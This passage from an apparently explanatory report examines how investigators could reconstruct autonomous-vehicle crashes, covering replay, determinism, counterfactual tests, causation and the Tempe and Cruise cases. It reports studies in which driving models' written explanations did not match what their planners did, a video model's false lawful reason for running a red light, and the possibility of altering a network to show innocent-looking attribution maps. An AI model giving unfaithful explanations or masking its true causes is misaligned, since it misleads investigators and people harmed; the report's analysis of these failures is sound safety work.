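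### Changing the scene

To test whether the text depends on the images, Manalu and colleagues painted out the object named in a trace as the reason for the decision, then ran the model again. They did this with 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new text never treated the missing object as still present, but the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. The team does not report how often this happened.

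A mention of a pedestrian in one of these traces is therefore evidence only that part of the network registered someone, just as a pedestrian in an object list would be. The planner may not have used that information.

The planner may rely on the car's recent motion rather than on the explanation the model records. *More Than Meets the Eye?* replaced the decision in its model's written trace with an incompatible one from another scene, and the planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Withholding the car's speed, motion history and navigation instructions during training lowered the score to 54.56. The paper also mirrored the sideways part of the motion history, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. The planned manoeuvre reversed, but the text still supported the original direction in every sample inspected.

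The team trained these models itself, and a commercial system may behave differently. Still, a planner like this could hold 45 km/h mainly because it was already driving at that speed, regardless of the reasoning in its trace about the road ahead.

### A stored history of explanations

The idea of keeping explanations for accident investigators predates these models. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design with three parts: a controller that maps what the car senses to an action, a component that checks the controller against safety rules, and a component that explains each action in words or pictures. The car would store the explanations alongside the actions.

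In one example, a self-driving car and a car with a human driver both try to turn left at a four-way intersection without signals, misjudge each other's timing and collide, possibly with no witnesses. The self-driving car has stored its action at that moment, a justification for it and an estimate of the remaining risk. The proposal is that investigators could use this record to establish which car made the wrong decision, and then who should pay.

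This relies too heavily on the justification, which comes from only one of the two parties to the crash. If it reads "turning left because the other car has stopped", camera images or the other car's recorder could show whether the other car had stopped, but not whether the controller turned for that reason. The risk estimate may be more useful, because the system calculated it before the outcome was known. Investigators would ask different questions about a car that turned despite recording a high risk than about one that recorded almost none. The 2021 paper illustrates the design with this invented case and does not test whether stored explanations would match a controller's decisions.

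### The questions in the Molly problem

An International Telecommunication Union (ITU) group used the Molly problem, in which an empty car hits a girl and there are no witnesses, to work out what a car should be able to report. ITU's *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023) sorts the questions under four headings and gives the share of survey respondents who expected the software to recall each answer.

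| Heading | What the car should recall | Share expecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Time, place and speed of the collision | 98–99% |
| Hazard | Whether and when it detected Molly | 96% |
| Hazard | Whether and when it detected her as a human | 90–91% |
| Hazard | When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% |
| Mitigating action | Whether it acted, when, and what it did | 96–98% |
| Outcome | Whether its behaviour endangered people or property | No figure given |

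Almost all of these questions could be answered from a log, so the ITU group proposed a common data format. Each car would convert its internal picture of the world into a list of road users with times, positions, speeds, classifications and confidence levels, and send it to a separate safety assessment system. An end-to-end model may have no such list, or may not use it for planning.

The list of questions does not include why the car reacted late, which a written explanation could help answer. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, argues that a record of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would give investigators of a Molly-type crash clues to the cause. But this holds only if the explanations are comprehensive and someone can guarantee that they are correct and faithful.

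Atakishiyev and colleagues showed how far an explainer outside the driving system can fall short of that. In their later paper, they gave Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about video, six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds. It answered correctly on the three clips of real driving and failed on the three simulated ones:

- Asked why the car was turning left when it was turning right, it answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic.
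- A leading question produced a red traffic light in a scene that had no traffic light.
- When the car drove through a red light, the model explained that the light had turned green.

Six hand-picked clips aren't enough to estimate an error rate. The harder questions were also asked about the simulated footage, so the trial doesn't show whether the questions or the footage caused the failures. The kinds of error are still instructive, because investigators and lawyers also ask leading questions, and the answer about the red light gave a lawful reason for an unlawful act.

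### Text and heat maps as crash records

Text takes up very little space. A trace with 100 characters per frame, at ten frames a second, takes up about 14 kilobytes for the 14 seconds around a crash, compared with 2.6 megabytes for coarse heat maps from eight cameras. Text is also easier to understand. Omeiza notes that people without technical training find heat maps hard to interpret.

A recorded trace also has an advantage as evidence because the model produced it during the run that ended in the crash, so it doesn't depend on an analyst's choice of method. The original is worth keeping because models usually generate text with some randomness, and a rerun may produce a different sentence. When the planner reads the text, an analyst can edit the stored sentence and see whether the path changes.

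Text can state why a car did not act, which is very difficult to show with a heat map. For example, NVIDIA's training data includes cases in which a pedestrian seems about to cross but the car has priority and drives on. Driving models are not yet good at this kind of reasoning. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions to 13 models, including some about "dormant" road users, who do not affect the car now but could within half a second. The models averaged 48.5% on the questions about dormant users, while guessing would score 45.8% on the benchmark as a whole. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path.

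A heat map scores every part of the image, but a trace includes only what the model selects. NVIDIA's labelling rules favour the immediate cause and leave out anything that did not affect the decision. If a trace doesn't mention a pedestrian, an investigator therefore can't conclude that the network missed them. False text can also be as fluent as true text, which makes it harder to spot than a bad heat map, such as one that highlights the sky.

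### Two traces from the imagined crash

Suppose the car in the imagined crash stored this trace 1.2 seconds after the pedestrian came into view, at a distance of 20 m: "Keep speed since the person with the bicycle is waiting at the kerb." The camera images show that the person was already in the road, but the false sentence is still useful to the investigator. Because it mentions the bicycle, at least the part of the network that generates text had registered the pedestrian, which makes the missed-pedestrian account hard to defend. The sentence also gives a reason for not braking, which supports the no-crossing account. That support is much stronger if the analyst changes the sentence to "Stop for the person crossing" and the stored model then plans to brake.

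Suppose the only trace was recorded at 1.92 seconds, when the car began to brake, and reads "Brake hard because a pedestrian has suddenly stepped out." This sentence would pass NVIDIA's consistency check because the car did brake. But the reason it gives is wrong, because the pedestrian had been in view for almost two seconds. An investigator who had the images could refute it in minutes, but without them it would look like evidence that the pedestrian caused the crash.

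A model like Alpamayo 2 Edge might have stored no text before the braking began. That would suggest the model had treated the scene as routine, which it could have done either because it missed the pedestrian or because it predicted that they would stop.

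## Replaying the drive to test what caused the decision

When a car has stored no text from before it braked, or text that nobody can check, an analyst can replay the drive by feeding the stored sensor data into the stored model. If the outputs match those from the road, the analyst can change one thing, such as removing the pedestrian from the picture, and see whether the decision changes. This tests the cause more directly than a heat map or a sentence does, but it requires much more data from the drive.

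### What a replay needs

*Execution replay and debugging*, a paper on ordinary software, sets out the basic principle. The code and the input determine what a program does, so a rerun matches the original only if both are the same. Some inputs, such as signals that interrupt the program, also have to arrive at the same moment as before. For a driving model, that means keeping:

- the data from every sensor, in the form in which it reached the network, along with other inputs such as the car's speed and route;
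- the exact weights and the software around them, including the code that crops and corrects the images;
- the model's memory of earlier frames at the point where the replay starts, or enough earlier frames to rebuild it;
- the timing, such as which camera image the system combined with which lidar scan, and whether it skipped any frames.

A replay also has to restore the model's memory, which is easy to overlook. Under the 2026 UN rules, the images from the imagined crash would begin 3.8 seconds before the pedestrian came into view. At ten frames a second, that gives the model 38 frames to refill its memory. This is plenty for a model that looks back two seconds, but a model with no fixed limit could still hold information from a minute earlier. A recorder could solve this by occasionally saving a snapshot of the memory, as long as it keeps the snapshot. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic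 Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* points out that a recorder with limited space has to protect the entries a replay needs. If it always overwrites the oldest entry, it may delete the only usable starting point and keep thousands of later entries that can't be replayed without it.

Timing causes problems mainly in modular systems, because messages from modules running at the same time can arrive in a different order on a rerun. *Pylot* (2021) describes a research platform designed so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The platform can also log the sensor data, each module's output and how long each module took. The running times would matter in the imagined crash, where 0.16 seconds determined whether the car could stop.

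### What IEEE 7001 asks for

The standard that comes closest to asking for a replay is IEEE 7001, which IEEE (2021), an engineering association, lists as active. It is voluntary and covers all autonomous systems, from toys to cars. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines levels of transparency for five groups of people, among them accident investigators. Each level for investigators includes the ones below it:

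| Level | What a robot's makers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident and plays them back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also contains high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

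Level 2 covers most of what a replay needs apart from the model. Level 4 is the difficult one for a neural network. According to the published standard, quoted in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024), nobody can determine the reasons for a complex network's decisions. The standard recommends that the system periodically send all the network's weights (its connection strengths) to the event data recorder. Investigators could then rebuild the network and try to reproduce the outputs that led to the incident.

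The advice is sound, but storing the weights in every crash record would be wasteful. A network with a billion two-byte weights takes up 2 GB, far more than an ordinary crash recorder is built to hold. Unless the network learns while driving, its weights change only when the company installs an update, so the company could keep one copy of each version and the car could record only the checksum of the version it is running. The company would also have to keep the surrounding software with the weights, because the network will give different answers if its input images are cropped differently.

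Pattinson and colleagues caution that a rebuilt network, even with Grad-CAM maps, is not a record of how the car made its decision, though it may be the only information available. The caution is fair, but an analyst can experiment on a replay, which isn't possible with a record. Members of the IEEE working group also worried that a log containing the system's own interpretation of events could introduce bias or error. That is a reason to store the inputs and the model first, and explanations only in addition.

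### What updates destroy

An update can replace the model on the car within days of a crash, leaving only whatever copy the company has kept. It may also replace the code that prepares the images or the libraries that do the arithmetic. The old weights may still run with the new libraries but give slightly different results, without any warning to the analyst.

Keeping every version of the software takes little space. If a complete copy fills 50 GB and the company releases one each month, five years of releases take up 3 TB, which fits on a single hard drive. Keeping working examples of each onboard computer is harder, but it matters because the software's numerical results also depend on the chip.

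### Why the same model can give a different answer

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With common 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics chip adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and the software.

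How much this matters depends on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports running a language model ten times on each of seven types of graphics processor. The internal values were identical across all runs on the same type. They also matched between closely related products, but not between generations of chip. *Mind the Gap* (2025), however, found that 10,000 runs of one operation on an AMD chip, with identical inputs, produced three different outputs. Earlier research cited in *The Integer Alibi* (2026) found that the choice of algorithm for one type of layer can change a network's output, sometimes on the same platform.

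Most of these differences are tiny. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026), which covers networks that read medical images, explains that a small numerical difference is harmless if one answer scored well above the others, but can change the answer if the scores were close. In the imagined crash, a planned speed of 12.4001 m/s instead of 12.4 would make no difference, but a pedestrian score of 0.4999 instead of 0.5001 could drop the pedestrian from the object list if the cut-off is 0.5. This is a problem for the replay because a borderline detection might be what caused the crash.

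Decoding image files can cause larger differences than the arithmetic does. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports an experiment that used the same stored photographs on five phones. Two phones gave different results from the other three because they decoded JPEG files, a compressed format, differently. All five agreed when the photographs were stored as PNG files, which lose nothing in compression. A crash laboratory that decodes the car's images with its own software could run into the same problem.

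An analyst should therefore measure how reliably the replay reproduces the recorded decision. For agents built on language models, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a rerun leads to the same action. For a car, the analyst could run the replay 100 times and report how many plans fall within, say, 0.02 m/s of the recorded one. The tolerance must be much smaller than the effect under investigation.

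An analyst who doesn't have the same type of chip as the car can still check a replay. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* proposes dividing the difference between the claimed and replayed values by the difference that a change of hardware normally causes. A ratio near 1 is consistent with a change of hardware alone, while a ratio far above 1 suggests that something else differs, such as the software settings. The method was tested on a language model, but the same comparison could reveal that a carmaker had supplied the wrong version of its driving model.

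### When the car would have gone somewhere else

The stored images show the road as it looked from a car doing 45 km/h. If a changed model had braked earlier, the car would have been further back on the road by the next frame, and no camera recorded that view. A replay of the stored images is therefore reliable only until the car would have moved differently. After that, the analyst needs a simulator.

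*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) defines a deterministic simulation as one that always gives the same result from the same history of states and actions. Many driving simulators don't meet this definition. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could give different results when repeated. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of one simulation with identical settings. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the program that chose the control commands was not deterministic.

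Small differences can grow because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes how they can spread through this loop until the vehicle follows a different path. One remedy, from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to run the test in two simulators and trust the results more when they match. This helps with quirks of a single simulator but not with mistakes common to both, such as pedestrians who look too clean or too regular.

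For the imagined crash, the analyst may not need a simulator. The analyst mainly needs to know whether the model planned to brake before the car was 13 m from the pedestrian. The real car held its speed up to that point, so the stored images are the right ones to replay, and the analyst can work out the rest with simple arithmetic.

### Recorded and recomputed attributions

A recorded attribution shows what the onboard software calculated during the drive that ended in the crash, so nobody has to rebuild the model's memory or find the right chip. But it is limited to the output and method that someone chose beforehand.

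A recomputed attribution avoids that weakness, but it shows only what a copy of the model does with a copy of the inputs. The copied model may be the wrong version, start with an empty memory, or receive images that compression has altered.

The recorded scores and the replay are most valuable together. Suppose the scores recorded in the imagined crash add up to −0.097 m/s. If the same method gives −0.096 in the laboratory, with the same bright and dark areas, then the replay is probably using the right model, images and memory. If it gives −0.03, something is missing from the replay.

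Comparing the replayed maps with the recorded ones can also reveal tampering that comparing the plans would miss. A network can be altered so that it drives as before but produces innocent-looking maps. If a company altered its copy after the crash, the replayed plans would still match, but the maps would differ from those the car recorded. If the company altered the network before installing it, the maps would match and both would be misleading. Matching maps therefore show that the replay reproduced the original calculation, but not that the maps accurately represent what caused the decision.

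### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, the analyst replays the drive with one thing changed to see whether the decision changes. Three such tests would be useful for the imagined crash.

| Change | If the car now plans to brake in time | If the plan stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | Not expected, and a sign that the editing disturbed the network | The network either missed the pedestrian or gave them no weight |
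| Brighten the pedestrian | Poor visibility probably contributed, which supports the missed-pedestrian account | Poor visibility alone does not explain the decision |
| Insert an earlier detection into the object list | Late detection was the problem, and the later stages worked | The fault lies in prediction, planning or a later stage |

Removing the pedestrian could also raise the planned speed slightly, which would count against the missed-pedestrian account.

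It is better to brighten only the pedestrian, then brighten an equally large patch of empty road as a comparison. Brightening the whole scene would be a poor test because lighting changes alone shifted plans substantially in experiments by Yang, Huang and colleagues.

The third test works only if the system's planner uses an object list. *Pylot* offers a version for simulated driving. Its "perfect" modules take the true positions of objects from the simulator, so engineers can test the planner without perception errors. After a real crash, investigators would have to work out the pedestrian's position from the images and measurements of the street.

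The objection to person-shaped gaps in a lidar scan also applies to edited images, because a painted-over pedestrian may leave a smear or blurred edge unlike anything in the network's training data. If the plan changes, the smear might be the cause. The analyst can paint over a similar patch elsewhere in the image to see how strongly the network reacts to the editing itself, or fill the gap in several ways to see whether the result holds. A real image of the same street at the same hour without the pedestrian, perhaps from another car in the fleet, would be better still. None of these checks fully answers the objection, because the network might react to a smear in the middle of the road but not to one at the edge. Inserting a detection largely avoids the problem, since a pedestrian at 30 m is an ordinary entry in an object list.

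Some tools that offer counterfactual explanations never run the car's model. In *A Framework for Explaining Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Cars*, Wahbi, Mansy and colleagues simulated crashes in CARLA and recorded facts such as whether the brakes and the obstacle detector were working. They then trained a separate model, a random forest, to predict from these facts whether the car would crash, and searched for changes to the facts that switched the prediction from "crash" to "no crash". In one case, the result was that the car would have missed a street barrier if its obstacle detector had been working with a range of 44 m. This result comes from the random forest, so it is true of the car only as far as the forest imitates the car. The changes can also be larger than necessary. In another case, they included both repairing the brakes and cutting the detector's range from 60 m to 33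 m, though Wahbi and colleagues note that the repair alone might have been enough.

### Tools that search for the cause

Engineers have automated part of this work for modular systems. *ACAV* describes a tool that reads the log without rerunning the drive. The tool uses the later part of the recording to find where each road user went, and compares this with the car's prediction. If the prediction was right, it checks the planned manoeuvre, then the planned speed, and finally whether the car followed its plan.

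Its developers ran 1,260 simulated tests and analysed 110 of the resulting crashes. The tool cut the recordings by 62% on average while keeping 94% of the safety-critical frames. It found causal events in 103 crashes, and the other seven were light scrapes. The most common finding, a vehicle out of control, appeared in all 103 because every crash took place in simulated rain or snow, so it does little to explain any particular crash.

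A harder test used 1,206 crashes of a system in which the developers had planted faults. The tool was right in 96% of the cases with a prediction fault and 86% of those with a planning fault. It treated an event that lasted much longer than the others as the main cause. This rule could mislead in the imagined crash, where a delay of 0.16 seconds might be the whole cause. The tool also has no category for a missed detection, so it isn't designed to confirm the missed-pedestrian account.

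Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, go further and rerun the accident with changes. Their tool works in four steps:

1. Rebuild the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users.
2. Change the surroundings as little as possible until the accident disappears. Whatever had to change is the trigger.
3. Compare the messages from the two runs to find the module whose output first went a different way.
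4. Change that module's settings as little as possible, with the original surroundings, until the accident disappears again.

The car must behave almost as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise the tool could "prevent" every crash by leaving the car parked.

In one case, a research system called LAV stopped in a roundabout. A red truck ahead looked slightly like a red traffic light, and the braking network output a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, above the software's threshold of 0.1. The accident no longer happened when the tool either removed the truck or raised the threshold. In another case, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 m/s as parked because its threshold for a stationary object was 0.99 m/s.

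Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. It found a trigger for every type and a responsible setting for ten of them. Apollo has more than 1,100 settings. Comparing the two runs narrowed the search by 86% on average, and without that step the search found nothing in 12 hours.

These results are good, but the accidents began in a simulator, so a simulator could recreate them well. After a real crash, the rebuilt scene would show the network an artificial pedestrian, and a fault that depended on the real one's coat or bicycle might not reappear. The tool also looks for a badly chosen setting, but changing a setting can prevent a crash without necessarily correcting the mistake that caused it. Feng and colleagues say that for an end-to-end model, the tool can identify only the trigger. In the imagined crash, that would probably be the pedestrian, which investigators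 would already know.

### But-for causes

All these tests rely on the idea of a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. The red truck and the threshold of 0.1 were both but-for causes of the stop in the roundabout. An event can have many such causes, and the but-for test doesn't rank them or determine who was at fault.

The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough on its own to cause the crash. Suppose the planner in the imagined crash asked for braking at 12 m when it should have done so at 13.5 m, and the brakes also responded 0.08 seconds late, during which the car travelled another metre.

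| What works properly | Braking begins at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 m | Impact at 18 km/h |
| Planner only | 12.5 m | Impact at 9 km/h |
| Brakes only | 12 m | Impact at 13 km/h |
| Both | 13.5 m | Car stops half a metre short |

When a planner fault and a brake fault would each have caused the collision alone, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the but-for test wrongly rules out both as causes. Hiding one object at a time gives a similar false result when a pedestrian and a bicycle would each make the car brake, because the car still brakes for the one that isn't hidden.

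An analyst who also corrects faults in pairs will find the answer here, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and a hundred suspected faults make 4,950 pairs. The tool from Feng and colleagues can change several settings at once, but only within the module it has singled out, so it would miss a combination of faults in the planner and the brakes.

It also helps to describe the harm more precisely. Both faults were but-for causes of an impact at 18 km/h, though neither was a but-for cause of the collision itself. If an impact at 9 km/h would only have bruised the pedestrian, the planner's fault was a but-for cause of the serious injury.

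### From an output to an injury

An attribution or a replay explains an output of the model, but not how that output affected the car's motion or the injury. Suppose that removing the pedestrian raises the planned speed by 0.1 m/s. The pedestrian affected the output, but over one second the difference would change the car's position by at most 10 cm. Or suppose that brightening the pedestrian makes the model brake from 12 m away instead of 11 m. That changes both the output and the motion, but the car still hits the pedestrian at 13 km/h.

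Other causes are not in the log. The training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles. Engineers may have set a high threshold for braking because passengers complained about jerky rides, or allowed 45 km/h on a street where 30 km/h would have been wiser. The nearest crossing may have been half a kilometre away, and the street lamp may have been broken. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that collisions usually have a mixture of human, technical and environmental causes, and that there is no simple way to work out how much each contributed.

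We can test some of these causes with arithmetic. At 30 km/h, the car would have stopped in 5.8 m, so braking at 11 m would have been early enough. Speed was therefore a but-for cause of the collision whichever of the three accounts is true, and a heat map could not have shown that.

The effect of training data is much harder to test. An analyst would have to add examples of people pushing bicycles, train the network again and replay the crash. Even if the new network brakes in time, the examples may not be the reason, because two networks trained on the same data can differ by chance. The analyst would need to compare several networks trained with the new examples to several trained without them, and only the carmaker is likely to have the data and computers for that.

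### Weighing the three accounts

Evidence rarely proves one account, but an investigator can use probabilities to work out how far it should shift their opinion. Suppose the investigator, before looking at any records, gives the missed-pedestrian account a probability of 0.5, the no-crossing account 0.3 and the late-command account 0.2. These figures and those below are invented.

The first piece of evidence is a heat map for the planned speed, taken at 20 m, which marks the pedestrian only faintly. The investigator estimates how likely such a map would be under each account. It is likely if the network missed the pedestrian (0.8), nearly as likely if the network detected them but expected them to stop (0.7), and less likely if the network was already planning to brake for them (0.3). Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.40, 0.21 and 0.06. Dividing these by their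 total, 0.67, gives about 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09.

The map makes the late-command account less likely but barely distinguishes between the other two, because the map was only 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, times as likely under one as under the other.

Suppose the investigator has an object log instead of the heat map, and it shows that the system detected the pedestrian at 30 m. This entry would be very unlikely if the network had missed the pedestrian (0.05), since it could then only be a false detection that happened to be in the right place. It is likely under the other two accounts (0.9 each). The log therefore reduces the probability that the network missed the pedestrian to about 0.05, whereas the heat map slightly increased it. The probabilities of the other two accounts become about 0.57 and 0.38.

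The log is equally likely under the two remaining explanations, so it can't distinguish them, but a replay can. The analyst runs the unchanged model on the unchanged images and notes when the plan first includes braking. If the network expected the pedestrian to stop, the replayed plan should hold the car's speed until 11 m. If the command reached the brakes late, the plan should start braking by 13 m.

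Suppose the replay would produce a timely plan with probability 0.9 under the late-command account and 0.05 under each of the others. The 0.05 allows for an imperfect replay. The probability that the car holds its speed in the replay would then be 0.1 under the late-command account and 0.95 under each of the others.

| Evidence | Missed pedestrian | No crossing | Late command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
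| Faint heat map only | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Object log only | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Object log, and replay brakes in time | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Object log, and replay holds its speed | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

A replay in which the car brakes in time does not show what delayed the braking before the crash. If the car's computer was overloaded, it may have received the images late or skipped some, and a laboratory computer running only the replay would not reproduce that. The running times that *Pylot* records would show whether the delay came before or after the plan.

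If the car holds its speed in the replay, one more test can confirm the no-crossing account in a modular system. The analyst replaces the predicted path with the pedestrian's actual path and runs the planner again. If the planner now brakes by 13 m, the prediction was at fault. If it still doesn't brake until 11 m, the planner miscalculated the stopping distance or gave too much weight to a smooth ride, and better predictions would not have prevented the crash. An end-to-end model may have no predicted path to replace. The analyst would then have to edit the images to put the pedestrian further into the road, and show that the model was reacting to the pedestrian and not to the editing.

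## What logs showed in investigated crashes

Investigators seldom get an object log as useful as the one in that example, but they came close in two real crashes. Both happened at night and involved a modular system and a pedestrian, and in both the company gave outsiders access to its engineering records. The published findings draw on logs, video and interviews but not heat maps, so they show what an inquiry can and can't establish without attributions.

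### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was driving the car at about 45 mph, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the agency's conclusions, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the driving system in more detail.

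Uber's system sorted everything it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then predicted each object's path from the positions it had recorded for that object and a goal typical of the object's class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. At the NTSB's request, Uber played back the sensor data from the crash, and investigators built a timeline from it.

| Time before impact | Car's speed | Woman classified as | Predicted path |
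|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
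| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's class. Each time it relabeled her, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. When a label lasted for more than one reading, the system assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car.

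At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second so that the system could check for a false alarm or the employee could take over. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

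The recorded speeds can be used to make a rough estimate of how the one-second delay affected the impact speed. Based on those speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If the car had started braking immediately from 43 mph (19.3 m/s), its speed after t seconds would have been 19.3 − 2.5t² m/s. It would have covered the 22 m in about 1.2 seconds and hit her at roughly 35 mph.

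The delay by itself therefore added only about 4 mph to the impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph. An analyst who tested only the delay would have underestimated its importance, because braking built up too slowly for the extra time to reduce the car's speed much.

The Tempe log rules out the simplest version of the missed-pedestrian account from the imagined crash, because the radar detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact. It supports a form of the no-crossing account, followed by a command that the engineers had deliberately designed to come late. Investigators did not need to look inside a neural network to establish this.

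#### The unexplained labels

The log records each change of label but not its cause, and the NTSB's explanation of the cause is weak. Its final report says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. Elsewhere, the same report says the system could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk but assigned them no goal. That would explain why the system predicted her path badly, but not why it classified her as a vehicle. This gap in the explanation matters because the system could sometimes predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, provided it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

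An attribution might have helped with this question. An analyst could have taken the scan from 2.6 seconds before the impact and explained the "bicycle" and "pedestrian" scores. If the wheels and frame raised the first and lowered the second, the bicycle probably kept the classifier from recognizing the person. The analyst could then have deleted the bicycle's points, filled the gap with plausible background, and run the classifier again.

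Most of the labels came from lidar, so the attribution scores would have applied to points in a scan. A heat map of the camera image would have been less useful, because the woman becomes visible in the forward-facing video only about two seconds before the impact, shoes first. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the road much easier to see than it appears in the video, so pictures alone can mislead people judging a crash.

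Uber could repair the fault without knowing why the labels changed. It altered the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes, and it added jaywalking as a possible goal. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 m away, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

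This replay of a real fatal crash is good evidence that the new version would have done better, but it provides little evidence about which change mattered, because that version contained many. Uber also ran the test and reported the result itself. Running the old software with only the tracking repaired would have shown whether the lost positions were a but-for cause of the death.

Volvo built the car with an emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

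#### Causes outside the network

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road and the driving system. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. A video service's records showed that her phone was streaming a programme. The agency calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

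The NTSB named Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Supervisors rarely looked at the inward-facing video. About five months before the crash, the company cut the crew from two people to one. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported sometimes meeting people crossing between junctions. The agency also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

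Investigators established these causes from interviews, staff records and company procedures. Even a completely faithful attribution could not have revealed them. The technical log was still essential, because it showed that the company was relying on the employee exactly when its software was designed not to brake.

Investigators compared the speed and motion data in that log with 8 to 15 seconds of data that Volvo's own control modules had recorded around the impact, and confirmed that the two sets agreed. They had only Uber's records for the classifications and predicted paths. Representatives of Uber and Volvo were also part of the NTSB's group for this part of the investigation.

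### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet farther with her underneath.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise released both reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's engineers spent several days at the company going through the car's records frame by frame. They measured times in their reconstruction from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

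| Time from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits the pedestrian; robotaxi travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | Pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 s | Last correct classification of the pedestrian |
| −0.25 s | Robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | Robotaxi moves off again |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the system into a fault state |
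| 8.8 s | Robotaxi stops for good |

The system detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before contact and classified her correctly until the Nissan struck her. It began to lose track of her within a second of that impact. As the robotaxi reached her, its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane.

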